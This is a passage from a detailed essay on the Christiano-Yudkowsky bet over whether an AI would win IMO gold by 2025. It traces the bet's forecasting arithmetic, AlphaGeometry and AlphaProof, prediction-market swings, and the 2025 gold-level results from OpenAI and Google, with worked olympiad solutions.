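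The promise also commits him to something he did not spell out. If a gold would raise his probability of TAI by 2040, then four contests without a gold must lower it, and the two possible results, weighted by how likely he thought each was, must average out to what he believed at the start. Taking his forecast as exactly 8%, and writing x for his probability of TAI by 2040 if gold never came:

0.25 = 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × x

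This gives x = 0.218 / 0.92, or about 23.7%. The same calculation for a hard takeoff gives 0.26 / 0.92, or about 28.3%.

| Christiano's belief | In February 2022 | If an AI wins gold | If none does | Likelihood ratio of a gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 23.7% | 2 |
| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 28.3% | 2.3 |

The numbers are lopsided because Christiano expected no gold. He would learn a lot from being wrong and very little from being right.

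They also imply that he gave a gold by 2025 a 12.8% chance (0.08 × 0.40 / 0.25) if TAI was going to arrive by 2040, and a 6.4% chance if it was not. So even if Christiano had learned that TAI would arrive by 2040, he would still have thought a gold less likely than Yudkowsky did.

All this assumes that nothing else changed his mind between 2022 and 2025. But he would see plenty of other evidence about AI in those years, and his probability of TAI by 2040 might no longer be 25% by the time an AI won gold. It is then better to read his promise as a likelihood ratio of about 2 than as a commitment to end up at 40%. Even that ratio might need to be smaller if earlier results had already made a gold look likely.

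Christiano also said that if an AI won gold in some of the four years but not all, and could not solve the hardest problems, he would update in the same direction but somewhat less. He gave no figure for this case, which is the one that occurred. The 40% and 50% figures were for a stronger result.

### What the bet could not test

In Christiano's view, the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods of theorem proving, so the result would not bear much on deep facts about intelligence. It would not show whether extrapolating trends works, because theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate. Nor would it show whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, or whether huge investment in economically important AI comes before any takeoff, since theorem proving was neither crowded nor economically important.

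Christiano's case for a slow takeoff rested mainly on the claim that progress is smooth in crowded, valuable fields. Yudkowsky cited the Go program AlphaGo as a sudden jump, which Christiano had explained by saying that a large laboratory had moved into an area where individual programmers had previously set the pace of progress. He could have explained a jump in theorem proving the same way.

In November 2021 Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano would respond to a gold medal by saying that the earlier models had been small and cheap, so of course a much larger one could win. Christiano said he would not. He had already allowed for easy improvements and far more spending, and still did not expect them to be enough. He accepted that the forecast tested parts of his thinking other than his views about trends.

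So it is hard to see why a gold should have moved him further on hard takeoff than on the date of TAI. He might have reasoned that if theorem proving could improve suddenly, some neglected approach to powerful AI could too, which was close to Yudkowsky's view. But a gold won by a large, well-funded laboratory would also fit Christiano's account of AlphaGo. The update on timing seems easier to defend, because a gold by 2025 would show that AI could do something difficult sooner than he had expected, whichever theory of takeoff was right.

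Yudkowsky was not satisfied with the choice of question either. In a comment on the 2022 post, he stressed that he had first named several things he thought were more likely if Christiano was right than if he himself was, including a doubling of the world economy within four years and $10 trillion spent on training a single AI model. Christiano doubted that anyone would spend that much on one model before the dangerous period arrived. He offered a bet on economic growth, putting the chance of four consecutive years above 10% before 2045 at more than 25%, but conceded that Yudkowsky could hardly win it before 2045 unless the world ended.

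### Objections from readers

Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought a gold was unlikely, and some readers found this a strange basis for a bet. In 2021 one commenter proposed making the target easier until Yudkowsky's probability was well over 50% and Christiano's was still under 50%. Yudkowsky thought it would be extremely hard to find anything in the next five years that he put at 75% and Christiano at 25%. He wanted to start with small disagreements and build up a portfolio of bets.

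The forecasts could be scored fairly even though both were low. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky's 16% against Christiano's 8% would earn Yudkowsky one bit, the same as two thirds against one third. If none did, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, instead of the whole bit he would have gained with the higher forecasts. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want to claim more than a factor of two after a gold. He asked Yudkowsky to state a higher probability beforehand if so, which would let Christiano gain more if no gold came, but Yudkowsky stayed at 16%.

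The bet was also small. By his own forecast, Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits, and Christiano, by his, about 0.04. Each would have needed twenty or more such bets to expect to come out one bit ahead. Christiano made the general point that updates like these are slow and that a bigger portfolio of bets would have been better.

He was more uneasy about how many people agreed with Yudkowsky. One commenter believed most people working in deep learning would put the chance of a gold above 16%, and another gave 30%. Christiano guessed that most AI academics would side with him, but he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual position. If the first commenter was right, a gold would count against Christiano's judgment without showing that Yudkowsky's theory of takeoff had any special merit, because anyone who was simply optimistic about deep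 learning would have done as well or better.

Allowing four attempts also made it more likely that a gold would come on an easy paper. A reader suggested that gold was a better target than the hardest problem because luck would average out over six problems. Christiano disagreed. He thought it fairly likely that one of the four papers would be quite easy for a machine, and thought this possibility made up most of his 8%. In his own review, he had judged two papers in ten to be clearly within reach of a very good prover. If each new paper had the same one-in-five chance of being that easy, the chance of getting at least one in four years would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. A gold on such a paper would be weaker evidence than a gold on a typical one, but both counted the same in the bet.

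The hardest-problem prediction was supposed to avoid this, but it had its own weakness, which is that some problems are hard for students and easy for software. Inequalities are the clearest case. To prove that a² + b² + c² is never less than ab + bc + ca, a program only needs to find that the difference between them equals

½[(a − b)² + (b − c)² + (c − a)²]

Squares are never negative, so the proof is finished. A reader pointed out that Problem 3 of 2005, a harder inequality in three variables, would have a one-line proof if somebody had written a tactic to search for sums of squares and it found one in time. The reader thought an AI was more likely to solve the "hardest problem", as Christiano defined it, than to win gold.

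Christiano largely conceded the point. He estimated a 2–3% chance each year, or about 10% over four years, that a three-variable inequality would appear as the hardest problem, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would solve it. Multiplying these gives 5%, more than the 4% he had given for all kinds of hardest problem combined, though he would have to lower the 5% to account for the chance that nobody made a serious effort. He said it would be fair to mark him down if his prediction failed this way, but that the failure would be more a technicality than a lesson about AI.

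A former IMO silver medallist, who had served on the jury of another hard olympiad, thought Christiano had made the opposite mistake and set the two probabilities too close together. He said olympiad juries do not reject a problem because a computer could solve it by long calculation, provided the calculation would take a good student more than a few hours. In 2015, for example, the five easiest problems were two geometry problems that could be solved by calculation, an easy combinatorics problem, an equation to solve in whole numbers, and a problem that asked for an unknown function. A collection of specialised programs might score 35 on that paper and still be nowhere near solving Problem 6, a combinatorics problem.

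Christiano found this quite plausible. He agreed that 2015 was a good year for a machine, but thought that in a typical year it would still face problems it couldn't solve. If the medallist was right, a gold might show only that someone had assembled suitable tools and waited for an exam that fit them. In that case, an 8% forecast was too low for reasons unrelated to how soon AI would transform the world.

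The last dispute was over how much a bit of credit is worth. Christiano had first written that someone who trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a gold, or give Christiano about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight if there was no gold. Suppose each man starts with 1,000 points of credibility. After a gold, each man's points are multiplied by his forecast (16% for Yudkowsky, 8% for Christiano) and divided by the 12% average. Yudkowsky ends with 1,333 points and Christiano with 667, a ratio of 2 to 1. If there is no gold, the same calculation uses the probabilities they gave that outcome, 84% and 92%, and the 88% average. Yudkowsky then ends with about 955 points and Christiano with about 1,045.

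A reader called this far too strong and suggested multiplying the weights by about 1.05 and 1.005 instead. Christiano replied that his figures followed from a natural rule for combining experts, but that there were good reasons to apply it weakly. People already had other, overlapping evidence about the two men. The bet also compared a few hours of thought by each, whereas readers wanted to know whose model of AI was right. Christiano agreed that the passage about doubling was unreasonable as advice and moved it to a footnote.

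The reader seems to have been right. Doubling the weight makes sense for the next forecast about theorem proving, but a forecast about takeoff depends on arguments that had little to do with the bet. Alexander, who admitted he had not followed all the comment threads, advised his readers to "update a little towards Eliezer, I guess" if an AI won.

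## 2022 to June 2025: a silver score and changing forecasts

Soon after Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on their numbers, other forecasters turned out to have badly underestimated AI on an easier kind of mathematics. MATH is a benchmark of competition problems that ask for a final answer but no proof. In August 2021 the best models got about 7% of them right. Forecasters commissioned by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, expected a score of 52% by 2025, but a Google model scored 50.3% in mid-2022. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt wrote that the forecasters had considered such fast progress very unlikely, and that he and the experts he had talked to had underestimated it too.

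Alexander Wei, then Steinhardt's doctoral student, was more pessimistic still. Wei has said that in 2021 Steinhardt had him forecast how good AI would be at mathematics by July 2025, and that he predicted 30% on the MATH benchmark and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Wei later joined OpenAI, and in July 2025 he announced its gold-level score in a post that Willison (2025) quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. He described his forecast only then, so it was not pre-registered as Christiano's was, though few people would invent a forecast that makes them look so wrong.

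Forecasts for the IMO seem to have moved less than those for MATH. A reader of Steinhardt's 2022 post *AI forecasting one year in* was surprised that forecasters on the platform Metaculus had not changed their predicted date for a gold medal very much. Keeping the date was arguably reasonable, since a model can answer a MATH problem correctly without being able to prove anything.

Metaculus had opened that question, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*, in March 2021. Second-hand accounts put its median forecast at 2043 in mid-2021, 2029 in 2022, 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in 2024. The 2043 figure fits the median of 2039 that a commenter quoted to Yudkowsky in November 2021. The 2029 figure is harder to reconcile with the reader's remark, unless most of the ten-year drop came before the MATH result or well after it. The 2026 figure is right, since Metaculus showed a median of July 2026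 in October 2024, with half of the probability between March 2025 and October 2028.

### AlphaGeometry

Geometry had been Lean's weakest area, and Google DeepMind made its first big advance there without using Lean. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, which combines a deduction engine with a language model. It receives problems in a small language made for plane geometry.

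The deduction engine starts from the facts in the problem and applies rules of the form "if X, then Y" until nothing new follows. It also does algebra on angles, ratios and distances. From a − b = b − c and a − d = d − c, for instance, it can derive b = d, because both are halfway between a and c. It usually runs out of new facts within seconds or minutes.

The engine cannot add anything to the diagram, but many olympiad proofs need an extra point or line. For example, to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC with AB = AC, a student might mark D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the two angles are equal. In AlphaGeometry, the language model proposes a construction like this whenever the engine gets stuck, and the engine tries again. This can repeat for up to 16 rounds, with the search keeping as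 many as 512 alternatives open.

Hardly any geometry proofs existed in a form that a machine could learn from, so the researchers made their own. They generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, let the engine deduce whatever followed, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it needed. Some proofs relied on a point that wasn't needed to state the conclusion, and the model could learn from these points as examples of useful constructions. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which included such a construction.

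AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 IMO geometry problems set since 2000. The best earlier method had solved 10, and GPT-4, writing its proofs in prose, solved none. AlphaGeometry's new deduction engine solved 14 problems alone and 18 with construction rules written by people. With the language model added, the system therefore solved 11 more problems than the engine alone, but only 7 more than the engine with hand-written rules. AlphaGeometry still solved 21 when the researchers gave it a fifth of the training data, or when they instead kept only 8 alternatives open in the search.

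A coach of the US team recommended full marks for AlphaGeometry's solutions to the geometry problems from 2000 and 2015. Each year's exam had two, so AlphaGeometry would have scored 14 points in each, enough for a medal without attempting any other problems.

The 30 problems were the ones that AlphaGeometry's language could express, which excluded geometric inequalities and problems that mix geometry with combinatorics. AlphaGeometry solved 53% of all the IMO geometry problems of the previous 25 years, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved 83%, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). AlphaGeometry 2 had an engine about a hundred times faster and a language model trained on about ten times as much artificial data. Part of the gain also came from a richer language, which could express 88% of the IMO's geometry problems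 from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%, according to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025). Chervonyi and colleagues judged that AlphaGeometry 2 had surpassed an average gold medallist at geometry.

### AlphaProof

For the other problems, Google DeepMind built AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. Like OpenAI's 2022 prover, AlphaProof combines a neural network that suggests tactics with a search that tries them in Lean. It differed mainly in the number of problems it trained on and in the extra training it could do on a single hard problem.

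In the first stage, Google DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate problems from prose into Lean. The model translated each of about one million problems many times, producing 80 million Lean statements. OpenAI had only about 6,000 practice problems besides the theorems in Mathlib.

Many of the translations were wrong. Shortly before the 2024 contest, the translator got 60% of a sample of 50 IMO problems right on a single attempt. AlphaProof could still learn from a mistranslated statement by trying to prove or disprove it, and Lean would check the result in either case.

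The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. The network had already trained on code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. It then learned mostly from proofs that AlphaProof had found itself. A scheduling program picked a statement and randomly assigned AlphaProof to prove or disprove it. The scheduler prioritised statements that were new or that AlphaProof could solve only some of the time, and allowed more searching after a failure. Every proof or disproof was added to the training data.

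AlphaProof lost one point for each tactic it used, which rewarded short proofs. When a proof split into several parts, only the longest part counted, so it scored better by dividing a problem into parts of similar difficulty. This stage used about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day). The translation had taken another 100,000.

The third stage began only when AlphaProof could not solve a problem by searching. Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof then repeated its reinforcement learning on the variants and the original together. In Problem 1 of 2019, the task is to find all functions f that satisfy an equation. A useful variant might add the assumption that f(0) = 0, or require only a proof that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) − f(0).

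Hubert and colleagues tested the finished system on 258 past IMO problems, excluding geometry. It solved 33.2% with two minutes of searching on one chip and 43.7% with twelve hours. Training on variants of each problem raised the share solved to 53.9% after 50 TPU-days per problem and 58.3% after 500.

It was much weaker in combinatorics, where it solved 20.3% of the problems even after training on variants, compared with more than 70% in both algebra and number theory. The practice material may partly explain this, because the translator was also worst at combinatorics and translated only a third of those problems correctly.

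The researchers kept Lean solutions to these problems out of the training data, but the network may have been trained on prose discussions of some old problems. A new IMO exam would be a more reliable test.

### The 2024 contest

Google DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed its settings before the 2024 problems came out. It had also agreed in advance that two outside mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, would mark any solutions by the IMO's rules. Gowers is a Fields medallist who had won IMO gold as a student, and Myers had chaired the committee that selected that year's problems.

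People translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. The judges had said beforehand that they mainly cared whether the system could solve the formal problems, and students also receive the paper in their own language. Experts failed to formalise Problem 5, in combinatorics, on the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly formalised Problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof went on to solve, so hand translation probably made little difference to the score.

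Four of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, a difficulty the Grand Challenge's rule-writers had failed to resolve. Google DeepMind's translators left the answer blank. Gemini then proposed 500 candidates for each problem, and the right answer was among them every time. AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate, which eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6.

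Some readers later noticed that the published Lean version of Problem 6 contained the answer, 2, and suspected that somebody had supplied it. Gowers explained that the program had generated its own guesses and narrowed them down. This satisfies Selsam's requirement that finding the answer be part of the challenge, although a student would find it very differently.

On 25 July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together scored 28 out of 42 on that year's IMO problems. This was a silver-medal score, one point short of the gold that 58 of the 609 contestants had won. AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving a version written in the system's own language. AlphaProof solved Problems 1, 2 and 6, each after two to three days of training on variants of the problem, but did not solve the two combinatorics problems, 3 and 5. Gowers and Myers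 gave all four solutions full marks.

The silver score is less impressive as a contest result because AlphaProof took longer than students are allowed. Within their time limit, the combined system would have scored only 7 points, for the geometry problem. Epoch AI considered the time unimportant because engineers can usually speed a system up once it works. That is reasonable for judging what AI can do, but the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky had a time limit, so it was doubtful whether even the silver would count for the bet.

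The most striking part of the result was AlphaProof's solution to Problem 6, which only five contestants had solved. Gowers wrote that one of the program's non-obvious constructions was "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's preview of the 2025 contest, was less impressed by the proof as a whole. The problem concerns functions with a certain property. A person would build up to the result by proving general facts about these functions, beginning with the fact that they never take the same value twice. AlphaProof instead applied the given property over and over, in effect doing a long and tedious case analysis. None of the seven solutions in the official marking guide looks like AlphaProof's. Burnham thought this approach was probably a dead end for most interesting mathematics.

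Christiano had said in 2022 that a silver would not change his views, and the way AlphaProof reached it was close to what he had imagined. He recalled in a Manifold comment shortly before the 2025 contest that he had expected a theorem prover might solve the two easiest problems, geometry, and some standard types such as equations with an unknown function. He had thought such a prover would win gold in 10–20% of years. Even so, he put public progress in AI mathematics since the bet near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

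### How the odds rose and fell

An article that was later retracted leaked the silver score, and the Manifold market on the bet moved before the official announcement. Manifold recorded a rise of about 20 percentage points next to a comment on the article and a rise of 30 points next to a link to the announcement, though the two rises may overlap. Soon after the news, the price, which can be read as a probability, was 69%.

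The market's probability kept rising as OpenAI released language models that work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer, starting with o1 in September 2024. One trader concluded that an AI might not need special training in mathematics to win competitions, only more time to think about hard problems. By around the end of 2024, a trader on Manifold had called "the jump to 85%" a big change of mood from a year earlier.

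The price then fell for months. A second market asked whether an AI would win gold at the 2025 contest specifically. The related questions listed beside Manifold's *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO* show both markets' prices on several dates. The table lists these prices and the technical results in date order.

| Date | Technical record | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | No entrants in the Grand Challenge | Metaculus median: 2039 |
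| January 2024 | AlphaGeometry solves 25 of 30 geometry problems | |
| July 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 score 28 out of 42 | Manifold: 69% after the news |
| October 2024 | o1 has been out for a month | Metaculus median: July 2026 |
| Turn of 2025 | OpenAI announces o3, the successor to o1 | Manifold: about 85% |
| Late March 2025 | Leading language models score under 5% on the US olympiad | |
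| 17 April 2025 | | Manifold: 80% (2025 contest only: 68%) |
| 25 May 2025 | | Manifold: 69% (2025 contest only: 52%) |
| 7 June 2025 | | Manifold: 58% (2025 contest only: 45%) |
| 12 July 2025 | Three days before the contest | Manifold: 45% |

The usual explanation for the fall is the result from late March. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has the same format as the IMO and helps select the US team. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues gave the new USAMO problems to leading language models and had people mark the proofs. A trader on Manifold summarized the scores as below 5%, and thought they should make people who expected language models to win gold much less confident.

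The scores were a shock because the same models did very well in contests that ask only for an answer. Epoch AI traced the difference to training that rewarded correct short answers, which a program can easily check. This training can reward a model for a right answer reached by bad reasoning, but an olympiad grader would give that solution almost no points.

But the USAMO study can't fully explain the fall in the bet market, which was still at 80% more than two weeks after the study appeared. Most of the fall came between late April and July, when language models' results were improving. The evaluation project MathArena gave each model each USAMO problem four times, and Burnham interpreted the results as showing that the best models could now solve Problems 1 and 4. Google had also announced that Deep Think, an unreleased mode of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, had solved Problem 2.

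The wording of the bet also explains little of the fall, although it worried traders. The bet market depended on Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledging a win, and one trader feared that a company would present a model in December that had already seen the July problems. But the market limited to the 2025 contest, which did not depend on either man, lost 23 points between 17 April and 7 June, while the bet market lost 22.

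More likely, traders gradually lost confidence in both routes to gold. In May one of them wrote on Manifold that OpenAI's o3 "completely sucks at olympiads", which left AlphaProof as the main hope. The trader also doubted AlphaProof, because it could not do combinatorics, had arguably been lucky with Problem 6, and had needed days rather than the hours the rules allowed. Google had said very little about AlphaProof since the silver, and Burnham found it surprising that the company had published no results for it on the USAMO or the Putnam, the leading US university contest. Some traders also thought the IMO might choose problems that were hard for AI.

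Metaculus forecasts barely changed in the same period. On 4 July 2025, the related forecasts listed beside Metaculus's *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize be won?* (2023) gave 21 June 2026 for a gold by an open-source AI, about the same as in October, and 10 January 2026 for a gold by a publicly available language model. A laboratory could win gold earlier with a private system, so neither date is a forecast of the first gold by any AI. People who quote the Metaculus median to show how badly forecasters misjudged 2025 often leave out the open-source condition.

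### What Burnham said the 2025 results would mean

Burnham's preview discussed what the possible results would mean, which a price doesn't show. To separate results that would make headlines from results that would show something new, he asked what a problem requires beyond care and background knowledge. He named abstraction, creativity and depth (the number of steps in the solution). AI had already shown that it could handle long solutions. He was looking for creativity, because he thought it bore on whether AI could go beyond its training data and make discoveries in other fields.

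| Result at the 2025 contest | What Burnham would conclude | His probability |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof solves 2 to 4 problems and language models 1 or 2 | No progress, or a paper that was hard for AI | Not given |
| AlphaProof reaches gold | Possibly nothing new | 70% |
| A language model solves at least 3 problems | Language models are getting better at proofs | 60% |
| AlphaProof shows real creativity | A new ability | 5% |
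| A language model finds a creative solution, or solves Problem 3 or 6 | At least much better proof-writing, and possibly a new ability | 5% |

Burnham expected AlphaProof's result to depend on the mix of problems. By Evan Chen's ratings, eight of the previous ten contests had at least one hard combinatorics problem, but only three had two as hard as Problem 5 of 2024. In a contest with one or none, AlphaProof could reach gold by working through all the other problems, especially if the geometry was hard for students. Burnham therefore thought that AlphaProof had been a little unlucky in 2024, and that a gold in 2025 might reflect only better luck.

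His forecast for language models used two earlier medium problems as reference points. Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO needed careful use of known methods but not much creativity, and Deep Think had solved it. Problem 5 of the 2024 IMO needed more insight, and he knew of no AI that was close to solving it. He had tried it 100 times on o4-mini-high, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, without success. He thought a language model could solve four of the six problems at the 2025 IMO if both medium problems were like the USAMO one, but might solve only two if both were like the 2024 IMO one.

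Burnham also wanted people to check each solution for obscure knowledge before drawing conclusions from it. One USAMO problem was related to Gabriel graphs, which the organisers probably did not expect any contestant to recognise. The language models recognised them but still failed to solve the problem.

Burnham gave no probability for a gold by a language model, which happened about two weeks later. His other numbers imply that he thought it unlikely. A system with five complete solutions must have solved Problem 3 or Problem 6, and he gave that at most a 5% chance. Four complete solutions had been enough for gold in only three of the previous ten years. If he had given a language model a one-in-five chance of solving all four of the easier problems, that would add 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percentage points, for a total of about 11%. This is not far above Christiano's 8%, although Burnham was forecasting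 one contest after an AI had achieved a silver score, and Christiano had been forecasting four contests before any AI had entered.

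## July 2025: language models reach the gold score

The 2025 contestants sat their two papers on 15 and 16 July on Australia's Sunshine Coast. On 19 July, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved Problems 1 to 5, for 35 points out of 42. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score on the same five problems for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. The gold cutoff was also 35 points.

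Both models read the official problem statements, wrote their proofs in ordinary prose and kept to the contest's limit of four and a half hours per paper. Google did not use AlphaProof, its Lean system from the year before, although other companies attempted the problems in Lean. Official IMO coordinators marked Google's proofs, and OpenAI hired three former IMO medallists to mark its model's proofs.

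### What the companies disclosed

In the posts that Willison collected, Wei credited OpenAI's result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and to more "test-time compute", meaning that the model works longer before it answers. His colleague Noam Brown wrote that o1 worked on a problem for seconds and the new model for hours.

The reinforcement learning method is less clear. A program can't check a prose proof as it can a short answer, so training needs another way to decide which attempts to reward. Brown said the team had found techniques for such "hard-to-verify" tasks. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Sheryl Hsu, the third member of the core team, said the work included grading outputs that aren't single answers. OpenAI did not explain what did the grading, which is probably the most important missing detail. A grader that can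 recognise sound arguments in general might work well outside mathematics, but one that relies on features of olympiad proofs would not.

OpenAI also ran a lot of computation in parallel. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with the team, Brown said this had a "multi-agent component" but declined to give details. The four-and-a-half-hour limit therefore did little to restrict the total computation, as the Grand Challenge's organisers had foreseen.

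The term "general-purpose" describes OpenAI's methods more than its aims. Wei belonged to a group called MathGen, and he, Hsu and Brown spent about two months on a final push for this contest. Some people at OpenAI doubted they would succeed. Wei recalled that when he joined the company, he thought gold in 2025 was really unlikely. About two months before the contest, a colleague told Brown the chance was below one in three, but wouldn't bet on it because betting against the team would be "bad vibes".

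Google described its method in a little more detail. Luong and Lockhart (2025) write in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Deep Think explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before answering. The team gave this version extra reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data. They also gave it "access to a curated corpus" of good solutions to mathematics problems and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions.

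The word "access" could mean that the model trained on the corpus, as students train on old papers, or that it could consult the corpus during the exam, which students can't do. Luong and Lockhart did not specify which, and they did not publish the hints. Willison's post on Google's result, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, identified the corpus and the hints as the main difference from OpenAI, which said it had not built its model for the IMO. He added that neither model used tools or the internet.

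Neither company disclosed how much computing power it had used or how many attempts it ran in parallel. Outsiders couldn't test the models. OpenAI did not plan to release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months, and Google promised a version to selected testers first.

Both companies published their proofs, which are written in very different styles. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, called Google's "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". OpenAI's are full of fragments such as "So cannot. So indeed", and Wei described their style as "a little atrocious". His team could have had ChatGPT tidy them up, but posted the originals for transparency.

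### Five moderate problems and one brutal one

The table combines Chen's difficulty ratings with Burnham's assessment of the solutions for Epoch AI.

| Problem | Field | Task | MOHS | The two models' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | Cover a triangle of dots with lines | 5 | Correct, with far more algebra than people need |
| 2 | Geometry | Prove that a line touches a circle | 20 | Correct, by grinding through it |
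| 3 | Number theory | Find how fast a certain kind of function can grow | 25 | Correct, by the usual human route |
| 4 | Number theory | Find the possible first terms of a sequence | 15 | Correct, by the usual human route |
| 5 | Algebra | Decide who wins a game with numbers | 15 | Correct, by the usual human route |
| 6 | Combinatorics | Tile a grid with as few rectangles as possible | 50 | None |

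Chen rated five of the six 2025 problems 25 or below and the other 50. In Chen's ratings, which go back to 2000, only one other IMO had five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems had received a 50. Before the contest, Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30, so none of the five solved IMO problems was rated harder than one it had already solved.

Problem 3 had the highest rating of the five. It concerns functions f that take a positive whole number and return another, such that f(a) always divides

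b^a − f(b)^f(a)

for every choice of a and b. Contestants had to find the smallest constant c for which f(n) is never more than c times n. Because the condition holds for all a and b, a solver can learn a lot by substituting values. Setting both equal to n shows that f(n) divides n^n. Trying prime numbers then shows that either f(n) = n for every n, or every value of f is a power of 2 (counting 1 as a power of 2). From there it takes a short calculation to prove that f(n) is at most 4n. Finally, the solver needs an example that reaches this limit. The function that equals 1 at odd numbers, 16 at 4 and 2 at every other even number will do, since 16 is four times 4. Burnham's verdict was that "do the obvious thing" works here, and both models did it.

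Problem 4 mostly needs careful casework. Each term of a sequence is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the term before it, and contestants had to find every first term that lets the sequence go on forever. Starting from 72 works, because 36 + 24 + 18 = 78 and 39 + 26 + 13 = 78, so the sequence stays at 78. Starting from 12 fails, because 6 + 4 + 3 = 13 and a prime has only one proper divisor. In Problem 5, two players take turns choosing numbers, one with a limit on the running total and the other with a limit on the sum of the squares. One player's best plan is to choose zero until late in the game and then choose a single large number.

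Problem 2 shows how much had changed since AlphaGeometry, which needed a special language and a separate deduction engine. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Deep Think for International Mathematical Olympiad 2025* (2025) collects the model's submitted proofs. Its solution to Problem 2 adds a point that completes a parallelogram, then calculates lengths and angles to show that the line is tangent to the circle at that point. Chen's *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (2025) uses the same point but proves the tangency mainly by comparing angles.

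### Problem 1: a short step for people

Problem 1 was the easiest for students, and Burnham thought it might be the most interesting one for judging the models. It concerns a triangle of dots with n dots along each side. For n = 3, the triangle looks like this:

```
•
•  •
•  •  •
```

In the problem, n straight lines must together pass through every dot. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle. Contestants had to find how many of the n lines can be sunny. The answer is 0, 1 or 3, however big the triangle is.

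Chen's solution starts with the triangle's outer edge, which has 3(n − 1) dots. A line that doesn't run along a side can hit at most two of them, so n such lines can hit at most 2n, which is too few when n is 4 or more. At least one line must therefore run along a side. Removing that line and its dots leaves a triangle with one fewer dot per side and one fewer line. The number of sunny lines stays the same, because a line along a side is never sunny. A solver can repeat this until n = 3.

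The last triangle has six dots and three lines. If one line runs along a side, three dots remain for the other two lines. One of those lines must pass through two of the remaining dots, which makes it parallel to a side, and the other can be sunny or not, so there are 0 or 1 sunny lines. If no line runs along a side, each line must pass through exactly two dots. The only way to do this is to join each corner to the middle dot of the opposite side, and all three lines are then sunny.

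Chen reduces the problem from n to 3 in one sentence, and a drawing makes it clear why this works, while the models took paragraphs. Google's proof handles all the lines that aren't sunny at once. For example, in a triangle with five dots per side, the columns contain 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 dots. If two of the five lines are vertical, each of the other three can hit a column only once, so those three can't cover the column of five or the column of four. The two vertical lines must therefore run through those two columns. The same argument applies to lines parallel to the other two sides.

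The proof then has to establish that the dots left over form a smaller triangle. It writes each dot as a pair of coordinates (a, b), starting from (1, 1) in the corner, so that the dots are the pairs with a + b ≤ n + 1. Suppose the set has V vertical lines, H horizontal ones, D diagonal ones and k sunny ones, which add up to n. Subtracting V from a and H from b gives new coordinates a′ and b′ for each remaining dot, and

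a′ + b′ ≤ (n + 1 − D) − (V + H) = k + 1

This is the condition for a triangle with k dots per side. The k sunny lines have to cover all its dots without any other lines, and counting the dots on its edge rules out any k above 3. The case k = 2 also fails, because a sunny line can pass through only one of that triangle's three dots.

Burnham thinks language models lack the spatial intuition to see that removing a side leaves a similar triangle, so they work around this lack with symbols. He guessed that they only needed more time to do so. His explanation fits the fact that every publicly available model failed the problem. The length of Google's proof is weaker evidence for it, because the proof uses the same count of edge dots as Chen's and arguably ends more neatly, by reducing the question to triangles that sunny lines must cover alone.

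### Problem 6: the one neither model solved

Problem 6 is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 by 2025 grid, without overlapping, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square.

Here are two ways to do it on a 4 by 4 grid. Each letter marks one tile, and the dots are the uncovered squares.

```
.  A  A  A        A  .  B  B
B  .  C  C        A  C  C  .
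D  D  .  E        .  C  C  D
F  F  F  .        E  E  .  D
```

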